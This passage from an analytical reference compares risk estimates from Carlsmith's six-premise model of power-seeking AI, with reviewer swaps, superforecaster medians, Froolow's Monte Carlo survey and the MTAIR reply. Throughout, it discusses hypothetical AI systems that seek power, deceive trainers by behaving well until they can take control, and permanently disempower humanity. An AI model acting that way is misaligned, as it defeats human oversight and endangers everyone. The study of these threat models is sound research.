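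| Soares | 85% | not asked | 95% | 95% for all remaining steps | – | – | over 77% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |

Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team. Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist and may have misread the catastrophe premise. Soares gave his 95% for the alignment premise without assuming strong incentives to build APS systems, so it is not strictly comparable with the figures above it.

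The stated totals range from one in five million to more than three in four. The estimates in the alignment column also cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%, but they alone don't explain the differences in the totals. Anonymous 1 is more confident than Kokotajlo that alignment is hard, yet gives a total about thirty times lower.

### Swapping the alignment credences

We can test how much the alignment premise explains by swapping two people's credences in it and keeping their other answers. The table below shows this swap for Carlsmith and each reviewer who gave enough figures. All its entries were calculated for this reference, as were any later products and swaps not attributed to someone else. Wallace gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, so his row treats it as certain.

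| Reviewer | Product of own credences | Own product with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment | Carlsmith's product with reviewer's alignment credence | Own product if feasibility and incentives are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.009% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
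| Tarsney | 3.5% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 23.4% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 27.7% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 62.8% |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 16.0% | 9.6% | 51.3% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 10.3% | 5.0% |

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts alignment difficulty at 75%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and his premises multiply to a total of 43.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%. Using Kokotajlo's 75% in Carlsmith's model raises Carlsmith's total only to 9.6%, and using Carlsmith's 40% in Kokotajlo's lowers his only to 23.2%. Alignment difficulty therefore contributes a factor of 1.9 to the 8.5-fold difference between their totals. Disempowerment contributes more, a factor of 2.4, because Kokotajlo thinks misaligned systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage will almost certainly go on to take control.

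Substituting Carlsmith's alignment credence for that of Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, lowers Nanda's product to 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's. The two match only because Nanda's lower figure for incentives happens to cancel out his higher one for disempowerment.

Replacing Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment with 40% multiplies his total by 400, but the result is still only 0.009%. Raising it to 100% would give 0.02%. He gives disempowerment only 0.5% even after assuming that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems have already caused very large losses, so he has a separate reason to expect humanity to survive. In his review he asked for a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of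 the thesis establishes a version strong enough for the argument. Someone who rejected his view of instrumental convergence but shared his doubts about permanent disempowerment would still conclude that the risk was very small.

Anonymous 1 expects alignment to be hard (80%) but gives power-seeking only 10%, because they are optimistic that warning shots and feedback will prevent high-impact failures. Replacing the 10% with Carlsmith's 65% would raise the product from 2.3% to 14.7%. Replacing only the 80% with Carlsmith's 40% would lower it from 2.3% to 1.1%. Anonymous 1 is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what happens if large failures do occur, giving disempowerment 90%.

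The philosopher David Wallace also gives a total of 2%, but largely because he puts only a 10% chance on APS systems being feasible by 2070. If such systems were feasible and in demand, his other credences would imply a 21% risk. A reader who thinks the technology has arrived or soon will would therefore group him with Levinstein and Nanda rather than with Anonymous 1.

Excluding Thorstad, the highest product in the table is about 107 times the lowest. If everyone used Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise, the ratio would still be 45. Using his credence for disempowerment instead would reduce it to 34, and using his credence for feasibility would reduce it to 42. Alignment is therefore one of several large disagreements and does not explain most of the spread by itself.

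### Whether high credences go together

To some extent, reviewers who expect alignment to be hard also give the later premises higher probabilities, as they might if alignment difficulty affects those premises. Five of the ten reviewers in the swap table put alignment difficulty at 65% or more, and the median product of their power-seeking and disempowerment credences is 40%. Among the five who put alignment difficulty at 50% or less, the median is 15%.

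However, the pattern depends heavily on individual reviewers. The rank correlation between the alignment credence and that product is 0.41 across all ten reviewers, where 1 would mean that both rank them in the same order. Without Anonymous 1, it is about 0.8. If the two were unrelated, a group of ten would still show a correlation of at least 0.41 in either direction roughly a quarter of the time by chance. The reviewers are also not a random sample of any population.

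A correlation across people also does not show how any one of them would respond to new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland might give high figures throughout because they think alignment difficulty causes the later failures, or because they are pessimistic about institutions for unrelated reasons. In the second case, learning that alignment was easy would not change how they expected institutions to act if alignment were hard.

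Soares expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard, and he doubts that they would respond well to warning shots. Replacing Carlsmith's 35% for the alignment premise with Soares's 95% raises the total in Carlsmith's three-premise version from 4.6% to 12.4%. The reverse substitution lowers Soares's total from 77% to 28%. They disagree more on the premise about what happens after deployment, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%. Most of the chance of survival that Soares allows comes from the possibility that there is more time than he expects.

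Timing can also affect the alignment premise. Aschenbrenner expects APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, when people will have more experience and better tools. He calls his longer timelines an important part of his optimism about alignment. When he uses Carlsmith's timelines instead, he changes only the feasibility credence and gets a total of about 1.3%. But if APS systems arrived early, his reasoning would also support raising the figures for alignment and disempowerment.

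### The same 40%, with a different meaning

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both assign a 40% probability to the alignment difficulty premise, but Aschenbrenner thinks the vast majority of that probability comes from systems that are only "subtly misaligned". He expects developers to solve basic alignment problems because a system that ignores its instructions isn't very useful. He assigns much less probability to systems that deceive everyone for decades and then seize power.

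That distinction affects the rest of his answers. He gives catastrophe a low credence because he thinks people would try hard to stop a system with plainly terrible goals and would probably succeed. The systems that did take over would therefore mostly have goals that people did not much mind, such as maximising gross domestic product, properly understood, while neglecting opera. He also considers it plausible that an AI would have better values than humans, who acquired theirs through the crude process of evolution.

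Carlsmith rejects this selection argument. He expects that if humanity loses control, it will usually be because people could not stop the process, rather than because they did not care enough to try. He also doubts that an AI with slightly wrong goals would produce a good future. Pursuing GDP to an extreme could break its current link to human welfare, and he sees little reason to expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to develop human morality.

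They also disagree about whether competition would contain misaligned systems. Aschenbrenner compares an AI with companies and governments, which have great power and imperfect aims but keep one another in check. In his view, humans would have specialised AI systems for defence, and if one system got out of control, a navy could intercept shipments of computer chips or missiles could destroy its data centres. He finds it implausible that many different systems would fail in a correlated way that stopped them from competing.

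Carlsmith replies that competition among the AIs need not protect people. Humans compete constantly and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have very little power compared with humans as a whole. He also finds correlated misalignment very plausible, even if the systems don't cooperate, because alignment difficulty affects every developer. If he is right about this, a higher credence in alignment difficulty is also a reason to expect containment to fail. The premises are much less closely connected on Aschenbrenner's view.

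Garfinkel reads the alignment premise more narrowly. He is unsure whether relatively mild cases count, so he assumes a minimum level of seriousness and answers 15%. If subtle misalignment made up nine-tenths of Aschenbrenner's 40%, Aschenbrenner would be giving serious misalignment only 4%, which would make him more optimistic about alignment than Garfinkel even though his estimate in the spreadsheet is higher. The nine-tenths figure is invented, but it fits Aschenbrenner's description.

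Garfinkel identifies the alignment premise as the most important point of disagreement, and replacing his 15% with 40% does close more of the gap with Carlsmith than changing any other credence would. He argues that a system trained on human feedback would have to generalise extraordinarily badly to become a world conqueror, since people would penalise violence and coercion during training. He considers it an open question whether a dangerous AI is more like a plane that crashes, which bad engineering can produce, or like trousers that explode, which no normal method of making trousers would produce.

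Carlsmith worries that trainers will reward a system that behaves well only because it plans to gain power later. He is less worried that they will reward visibly bad behaviour. He agrees that the outlook would be much better if power-seeking were not a natural way for capable planners to fail.

Garfinkel also finds it hard to judge power-seeking and disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows economic growth, and these would require very different kinds of misalignment. He would prefer to estimate permanent disempowerment directly. Two reviewers who agree about the overall danger could easily divide it differently between the two premises, so it is safer to compare the product of their two credences than either credence alone.

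### Stated totals that do not match the products

Most of the stated totals match the products, apart from rounding. The clear exception is Kokotajlo, who gave a total of 65% although his premises multiply to 43.5%. Rounding or a small adjustment cannot explain this difference, but according to Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet, reviewers did not necessarily calculate their totals from the premises.

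The questionnaire asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. This cannot be higher than the probability that the first three are true, which is 52% on Kokotajlo's credences. Even if the last three premises were certain and he kept his first two credences, he would need an alignment credence of at least 94% to reach 65%. Either he included catastrophes in which not all six premises are true, or at least one of his separate credences is lower than what he believes.

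The spreadsheet's summary of his objections mentions the Multiple Stage Fallacy and an argument for giving at least some weight to pessimists. Both are reasons to raise a total without revising each premise.

How much Kokotajlo's total changes with alignment difficulty depends on where the extra 21.5 percentage points come from. If they come entirely from scenarios that do not depend on the alignment premise, replacing his 75% for that premise with Carlsmith's 40% lowers his total from 65% to 45%. If the whole 65% is proportional to the probability he gives that premise, the same change lowers it to 35%. The spreadsheet does not contain enough information to choose between these figures.

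Soares says that his 77% is probably a bit too low for similar reasons. He made the estimates quickly without properly correcting for the Multiple Stage Fallacy, and he thinks catastrophe could also happen in ways that the three premises don't cover. He does not say how many points either reason would add. Both he and Lifland object to multiplying the probabilities of steps towards disaster instead of starting from what survival would require.

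### The Good Judgment exercise

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They answered nearly the same questionnaire as the other reviewers, plus a question on whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the overall probability directly, as a check for the Multiple Stage Fallacy.

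The superforecasters first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The aggregate for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, May 2023 |
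|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in each of the first three premises, including alignment difficulty, and much less confident in each of the last three. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that the first three are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith.

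If Carlsmith used the superforecasters' 58% for the alignment premise, his total would rise to 7.4%. Using their medians for all of the first three premises would raise it to 10.3%, while using their medians for only the last three would lower it to 0.1%. Even if the superforecasters put the alignment premise at 100%, the product of their own estimates would rise only from 0.2% to 0.4%, because they think society would very probably prevent or contain the resulting failures.

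The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, as Carlsmith also calculates, while the superforecasters' stated median for the total is 1%. The last three medians alone multiply to less than 1%, so the product would fall short of the stated total even if the first three premises were certain. This gap can arise without any forecaster making a mistake, because the median forecaster can be a different person on each question.

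The product of the median probabilities for each premise can differ from the median of the forecasters' own totals, because the medians don't show how each person combined high and low probabilities. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. The first gives them 10% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Some forecasters may also have adjusted their totals directly, as Kokotajlo apparently did.

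In the supplementary questions, which covered a longer period, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4%, though the same caution about medians applies. That is higher than their 1% for power-seeking AI, but it covers another 130 years and does not require Carlsmith's sequence of events. The 40% for AGI can be consistent with their 80% for feasible APS systems because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith questions whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

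Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. His estimates already took into account that many thoughtful people consider AI risk lower than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of philosophy and ethics.

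Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap between their estimate and his comes from the premises about power-seeking and disempowerment, which concern what will happen, so good forecasters might have an advantage there. Carlsmith acknowledges that they may be better at weighing considerations, and that written arguments may not reveal this. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, partly because of this exercise and partly because markets and academic economists do not seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

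### A rare estimate of the misalignment share

Carlsmith's model excludes deliberate misuse, so most of the reviews can't be used to work out what share of existential risk from AI comes from misalignment. The forecaster Eli Lifland, however, estimated both the probability of catastrophe through the six premises, at 30%, and the probability of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe, at roughly 35% to 40%. Dividing the first by the second gives an implied misalignment share of 75% to 86%.

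The true misalignment share on Lifland's views is probably somewhat higher. He thinks the premises miss some scenarios, including ones where people deploy systems that are not even superficially attractive. Misaligned systems would cause the catastrophe in some of these scenarios, so part of the extra 5 to 10 points is also misalignment risk.

If we treat all of it as other-source risk, Lifland's figures imply a residual risk *q* of between 7% and 14%. The next table holds that range and his other premises fixed to show how the share depends on his alignment credence.

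| Alignment difficulty | Misalignment risk | Total AI risk | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Lifland) | 30% | 35–40% | 75–86% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 16% | 22–28% | 57–73% |
| 10% | 4% | 11–18% | 23–37% |

If Lifland's alignment credence is lowered to Carlsmith's, misalignment is still the larger source of risk, but at 10% it no longer is. The estimate also depends on where he draws the boundary between misaligned takeover and other catastrophes. Garfinkel asks whether humanity would count as disempowered if digital copies of human minds came to dominate the economy. Carlsmith answers that it would be an edge case if this happened through voluntary trade but most people, on reflection, would not have wanted the result.

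Anonymous 2 raises the more basic objection that Carlsmith's framing neglects correlations between catastrophes from human misuse and from misaligned AI. Misuse incidents might serve as warning shots that lead people to correct misaligned systems. A world with more small-scale misuse could then have a lower misalignment risk, and preventing every misuse incident could remove useful warnings.

The correlation could also be positive, for instance if careless developers made both misuse and misalignment more likely. Suppose misalignment risk and the residual risk *q* are both 5%, so misalignment accounts for 51% of the total. If misalignment risk doubles while *q* stays fixed, the share rises to 69%. If *q* doubles too, the share is only 53%, although the total rises from about 10% to 19%.

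## Monte Carlo versions of the six-premise model

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave one number for each premise. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates, writing as Froolow, instead surveyed 42 people about a modified version of Carlsmith's premises and ran a Monte Carlo simulation on their answers. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe, but the headline figure from the simulations is 1.6%.

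The essay won a third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average and has little to do with alignment.

### The survey

Froolow wrote the essay for an earlier competition by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the probability of catastrophe at 15% once AGI exists. Because that estimate assumes AGI exists, the survey has no feasibility premise and no 2070 deadline. Froolow also added a premise to separate "out-of-control" catastrophes, which AI causes against human intent, from "in-control" ones, which people deliberately use AI to cause. The respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally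 expert.

| Premise, given the ones above it | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are initially much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophic actions | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
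| This scales up to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of out-of-control catastrophe | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The second premise is the alignment-difficulty parameter, and it keeps Carlsmith's comparison between two engineering tasks. Froolow admits that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. The fourth premise has changed more. Carlsmith asked whether deployed systems would actually seek power, while the survey question covers only whether they will have the opportunity to do great damage. When respondents estimated the chance of disempowerment, they therefore had to allow for the possibility that a system with this opportunity would behave well.

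The experts' product is 1.58 times that of the whole group. Froolow attributes almost all of this difference to disempowerment, but the averages suggest it is less concentrated. Disempowerment contributes a factor of 1.33, deliberate tasking 1.11 and alignment only 1.04. Froolow concludes that there is no point in trying to convince non-experts that alignment will be tricky, since they already agree.

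### How the simulation works

Froolow took the sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. In each simulation, the computer picks one respondent's answer to each premise at random, then multiplies the six answers to produce a "synthetic point estimate". One simulation might combine the first respondent's answer on incentives, the twentieth's on alignment and the fortieth's on disempowerment. Froolow ran 5,000 simulations. He changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% because the analysis converts probabilities into odds.

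Low answers affect the results more than high ones because the model multiplies the six probabilities, so a single low draw can make the product very small. In Froolow's illustration, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of about 1%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would leave it there.

About 51% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concludes that it is more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk of this kind of catastrophe is below 3%. Froolow advises funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and to prepare a strategy for each case.

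When Froolow used either the experts' answers alone or adjusted answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of simulations gave totals below 3%. Merging some of the six premises to make four also made very low totals less common. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's original probabilities by no more than 1%, the simulation almost exactly reproduced Carlsmith's point estimate, so the skew comes from wide disagreement about the inputs.

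### Which premise separates low risk from high risk

In the summary and conclusion, Froolow describes the probability that alignment turns out to be easy as the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. In the results section, however, deliberate tasking and disempowerment are the most informative, and Froolow recommends asking about containment (whether people could stop a misaligned AI) ahead of any other single step.

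Both claims draw on the same set of density plots. Froolow labelled simulations below 3% "safe" and those above 35% "dangerous". For each premise, one curve shows the values in the safe simulations and another shows the values in the dangerous ones. If the curves overlap, as they do for incentives, the premise's value is little help in telling safe simulations from dangerous ones. For alignment, many safe simulations had low values and almost no dangerous ones did, so Froolow infers that a value of 20% would be good evidence of a safe world. The corresponding thresholds are about 60% for the premise that nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophe and about 50% for disempowerment.

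Part of this pattern is unavoidable because a product of probabilities cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Every premise in a dangerous simulation must therefore have a value above 35%, which rules out a value of 20% for incentives just as it does for alignment. The incentives curves overlap because hardly any respondents gave that premise a low value. To a large extent, the plots show how much respondents disagreed about each premise.

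The plots also don't show how common each group is, which Froolow warns makes them very easy to misread. As an invented example, suppose that safe simulations outnumber dangerous ones by seven to one, and that a certain alignment value is three times as common among the dangerous ones. A simulation with that value is still more than twice as likely to be safe as dangerous.

Another way to compare the premises is by how much the total would change if someone learned whether each one is true. The figures here were calculated for this reference from the survey averages. If alignment is definitely much harder, the 18.7% total rises to 25.7%. If nobody will deliberately task AGI with catastrophe, it rises to 29.9%, and if disempowerment definitely follows once a system has the opportunity, it rises to 32.8%. If any of these premises is false, out-of-control risk falls to zero. By this test, disempowerment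 is the most informative premise and alignment is third, which agrees with the results section. Alignment could still be the best *early* sign, because people may find out how hard it is before they know whether they could contain a powerful misaligned system.

This ranking assumes that the premises are independent. If hard alignment also makes containment harder, learning about alignment changes the estimates for two premises. The density plots cannot show this effect because the simulation draws a probability for each premise separately.

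They also use "safe" in a narrow sense. A low value on the tasking premise means someone probably will direct AGI to do something catastrophic. Froolow acknowledges that this scenario "involves an AI killing most of us anyway", but the simulation still counts as low-risk because the AI was under human control.

### The misuse question comes after alignment

Carlsmith's model already excludes misuse, because it considers only power-seeking that nobody intended. Froolow nevertheless says that the model does not distinguish in-control from out-of-control catastrophe. Froolow's extra premise makes it possible to estimate misuse from the same survey, but its place in the sequence produces a strange result.

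The calculations in this part were made for this reference. Let *a* be the alignment premise, *i* the incentives premise and *t* the probability that someone deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophe, given that alignment is hard. Let *r* be the product of the last three premises. Misalignment risk is then

*m* = *i* × *a* × (1 − *t*) × *r*

Suppose that every case of deliberate tasking ends in catastrophe, and count these cases as other-source risk:

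*o* = *i* × *a* × *t*

Both expressions contain *i* × *a*, which cancels out of the misalignment share:

*s* = (1 − *t*) × *r* / ((1 − *t*) × *r* + *t*)

With the survey averages, *t* is 37.5% and the share is 41%. The share stays at 41% whether *a*, the probability that alignment is hard, is 1% or 99%. If only one in ten attempts at catastrophe succeeded, the share would be 88%, again regardless of *a*.

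This is because the sequence stops when alignment is easy. It does not include the possibility that people would misuse an aligned AGI, so making alignment easier reduces the estimated risks of misuse and misalignment by the same proportion. This is hard to defend if, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, successful alignment may make AGI easier to misuse.

To repair the model, we need one more number, the probability *u* that someone deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophe when alignment is easy. Other-source risk becomes

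*o* = *i* × (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*)

The original sequence amounts to setting *u* to zero. Setting *u* equal to *t* gives the result the model would have produced if the misuse question had come first and its answer had not depended on alignment. The table compares the two results.

| Alignment premise *a* | Misalignment risk | Total, misuse asked second | Share, misuse asked second | Total, misuse asked first | Share, misuse asked first |
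|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1% | 12.4% | 41% | 41.6% | 12% |
| 40% | 10.3% | 24.9% | 41% | 46.7% | 22% |
| 72.8% (survey) | 18.7% | 45.2% | 41% | 55.2% | 34% |
| 100% | 25.7% | 62.1% | 41% | 62.1% | 41% |

Misalignment risk is the same in both versions. If the misuse question comes second, raising *a* from 20% to 72.8% multiplies total risk by 3.6 and leaves misalignment's share of it unchanged. If the misuse question comes first, the same increase multiplies total risk by only 1.3, and misalignment's share nearly triples.

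If easy alignment made misuse more likely, the total could barely change. With *u* set to an invented 60%, the same increase in *a* raises the total only from 59% to 61%, while the misalignment share goes from 9% to 31%.

The totals are implausibly high as estimates of AI risk. Froolow does not report them, and some respondents who expected someone to give an AGI catastrophic instructions may not have expected the attempt to succeed. The effect of the ordering does not depend on the exact numbers, but it is not visible in the 18.7% figure, which is the same wherever the misuse question comes.

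### Uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project replied to Froolow's main argument. They built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers.

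The MTAIR model can also replace each probability with a distribution to represent "meta-uncertainty", or doubt about what the right probability is. The distributions are logit-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, and the width of each curve can be set to match the spread of the reviewers' answers.

With Carlsmith's probabilities and no meta-uncertainty, the model gives a 5% risk. As the distributions widen, the median falls to about 0.75% because most simulations now include at least one low value. The mean stays the same because a few simulations give a much higher risk than before. Martin and colleagues conclude that being less certain about each step does not make the world safer.

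For any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*, the definition of covariance gives

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

E stands for the mean, and the covariance measures how much *x* and *y* vary together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means. Widening either distribution then doesn't change the mean of the product, as long as the distribution's own mean stays the same. The same holds for six independent premises. In the MTAIR model, widening the distributions lowers the mean very slightly, because the model holds the median of each premise constant instead of the mean.

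An example from Sandberg and colleagues shows why the same method made such a difference to the question about aliens. In it, the probability of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and the factors are uncorrelated. Using 0.1 for each gives an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and a negligible chance of an empty galaxy. Sampling the factors instead gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time.

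That question is about how often the number of civilisations falls below one, so the answer depends on the low end of the distribution. The average can be 100 even if many galaxies are empty, as long as a few are crowded. The question about AI is how likely a single catastrophe is, and that probability is the mean of the distribution. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% should consider a catastrophe 50% likely. Martin and colleagues therefore regard the apparent fall in AI risk as an illusion. They add that the effect reverses if a model lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, because extra uncertainty then raises the median risk.

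The MTAIR model also lets users combine the six premises with "outside-view" arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, and choose how much weight each receives. Suppose a user gives Carlsmith's 5.1% three times the weight of an outside-view estimate of 10% (an invented figure) and takes a simple weighted average. The combined risk is 6.3%, and its elasticity with respect to the alignment premise is 0.6 instead of 1, because the outside-view estimate stays the same when that premise changes.

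### Seven averages of the same survey

Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each simulation's total probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. This is a reasonable way to combine forecasts because it distinguishes 99.9% from 99% much more sharply than a simple mean does, and it has outperformed the simple mean in large tests on real forecasts.

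*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the simple mean of experts' probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the simple mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The simple mean is clearly right if one expert has the correct probability and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is easier to defend if each expert has seen part of the evidence.

Froolow describes the simulations as possible worlds, one of which is ours. On that description, the overall probability of catastrophe is the simple mean of the risks across the simulations. Around 5% of the simulations have a risk of at least 50%, so they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is already more than 1.6%.

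Froolow later worked out several other averages in discussions with readers. The table puts them beside those in the essay.

| Calculation from the 42 responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each premise by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each premise by simple mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Simple mean of the simulations | 9.6% |
| Median of the simulations | just under 3% |
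| Geometric mean of odds of the simulations | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the simple mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The second and third rows are almost equal, as the covariance identity implies for independent draws. If Froolow had used simple means throughout, the simulation would have left the estimate unchanged at a little under 10%. The essay instead starts from 18.7%, which very confident answers push up. An answer of 99.9% greatly raises a geometric mean of odds, but changing one factor from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a product.

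A few low answers have a similarly large influence on the 1.6%. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### What correlation adds

The last two rows of that table keep each person's six answers together, which raises the simple mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. Missing answers account for part of the difference, but most of it probably reflects correlation, since people who gave one high answer tended to give other high ones.

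Positive correlation between the premises' probabilities raises the mean of their product, as an example calculated for this reference shows. Suppose two premises each have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, so that each has a mean of 0.5. If the two probabilities are independent, the four combinations are equally likely and give products of 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. The mean is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5. If they are perfectly correlated, both are low or both are high, so the product is either 0.04 or 0.64. The mean is then 0.34, which exceeds 0.25 by the covariance of the two probabilities, 0.09.

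Correlation also makes the total more sensitive to alignment. In an example with two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, suppose we learn that the probability of alignment difficulty is 0.8 instead of 0.2. If the premises are independent, the mean total rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a fourfold increase. If they are perfectly correlated, it rises from 0.04 to 0.64, a sixteenfold increase. A simulation with independent draws would understate that change.

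The geometric mean of the products is 0.16 in both cases, because averaging logarithms removes the effect of correlation. This helps explain why keeping each person's answers together raised Froolow's geometric mean of odds by only 0.7 percentage points but raised the simple mean by nearly 8.

Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if whole-brain emulation (reproducing a human brain in software) turned out to be the best route to AGI, alignment might be easy, because the system would already have human values. The feasibility of AGI and the difficulty of alignment would then be correlated, and the simulation could not sample them independently. After initial experiments, Froolow concluded that the problem was not fatal but that addressing it would take a better statistician.

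After readers questioned whether the premises could be sampled independently, Froolow checked the correlations between the survey answers. There were more than chance would produce, and most involved the alignment question. Froolow found this reassuring because the low-risk results still hold if one or two premises are merged with others. But it is a concern for anyone who wants to measure the influence of the alignment premise, because independent sampling is least suitable for that premise.

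As with Carlsmith's reviewers, correlated answers do not prove that hard alignment would cause the later failures. The MTAIR model does not show whether it would, because it also draws the premises independently. Martin and colleagues say the true covariances are probably not zero, and suggest that a future model could include a distribution over degrees of alignment difficulty.

### Calculating shares from a simulation

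A simulation that includes both misalignment and other risks can produce several values for the misalignment share. The probability that misalignment is the cause if a catastrophe occurs is the mean misalignment risk divided by the mean total risk. The mean risks from all sources add up to the mean total, so their shares sum to 100%. The medians of the separate risks generally do not add up to the median total.

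The next table, also calculated for this reference, uses the two premises from the previous example as the route to misalignment. It adds a risk of exactly 25% from other sources and treats the two kinds of catastrophe as mutually exclusive.

| Quantity | Premises independent | Premises perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean misalignment risk | 25% | 34% |
| Share calculated from means | 50% | 58% |
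| Share calculated from geometric means | 39% | 39% |
| Average of the shares in individual simulations | 41% | 43% |

Geometric means understate the risk from misalignment here because its probability is uncertain, while the probabilities of the other risks are fixed. Splitting the route to misalignment into more uncertain steps would lower its geometric mean further, even if its mean probability stayed the same. Misalignment's apparent share of the risk would then depend partly on how many steps the modeller used for each route to catastrophe.

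Averaging the shares from each simulation causes a different problem, because it gives every simulation equal weight regardless of its total risk. In the correlated case, misalignment accounts for 14% of the risk in half of the simulations and 72% in the other half, so the average is 43%. But the total risk is 29% in the first group and 89% in the second. About three-quarters of all catastrophes therefore happen in the second group, where misalignment is the main danger, and misalignment causes 58% of catastrophes overall.

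## A model in which alignment races against catastrophe

In Carlsmith's model, whether alignment is much harder than the alternative doesn't change over time. But a problem that nobody can solve in 2040 might be solved by 2060, so the danger depends partly on whether the solution or the catastrophe comes first. Froolow built a second model around this question in "The Race to the End of Humanity", which EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists among the entries for 19 May 2023. The essay argues that AI risk modellers spend too much effort refining their probabilities and too little questioning how the probabilities fit together.

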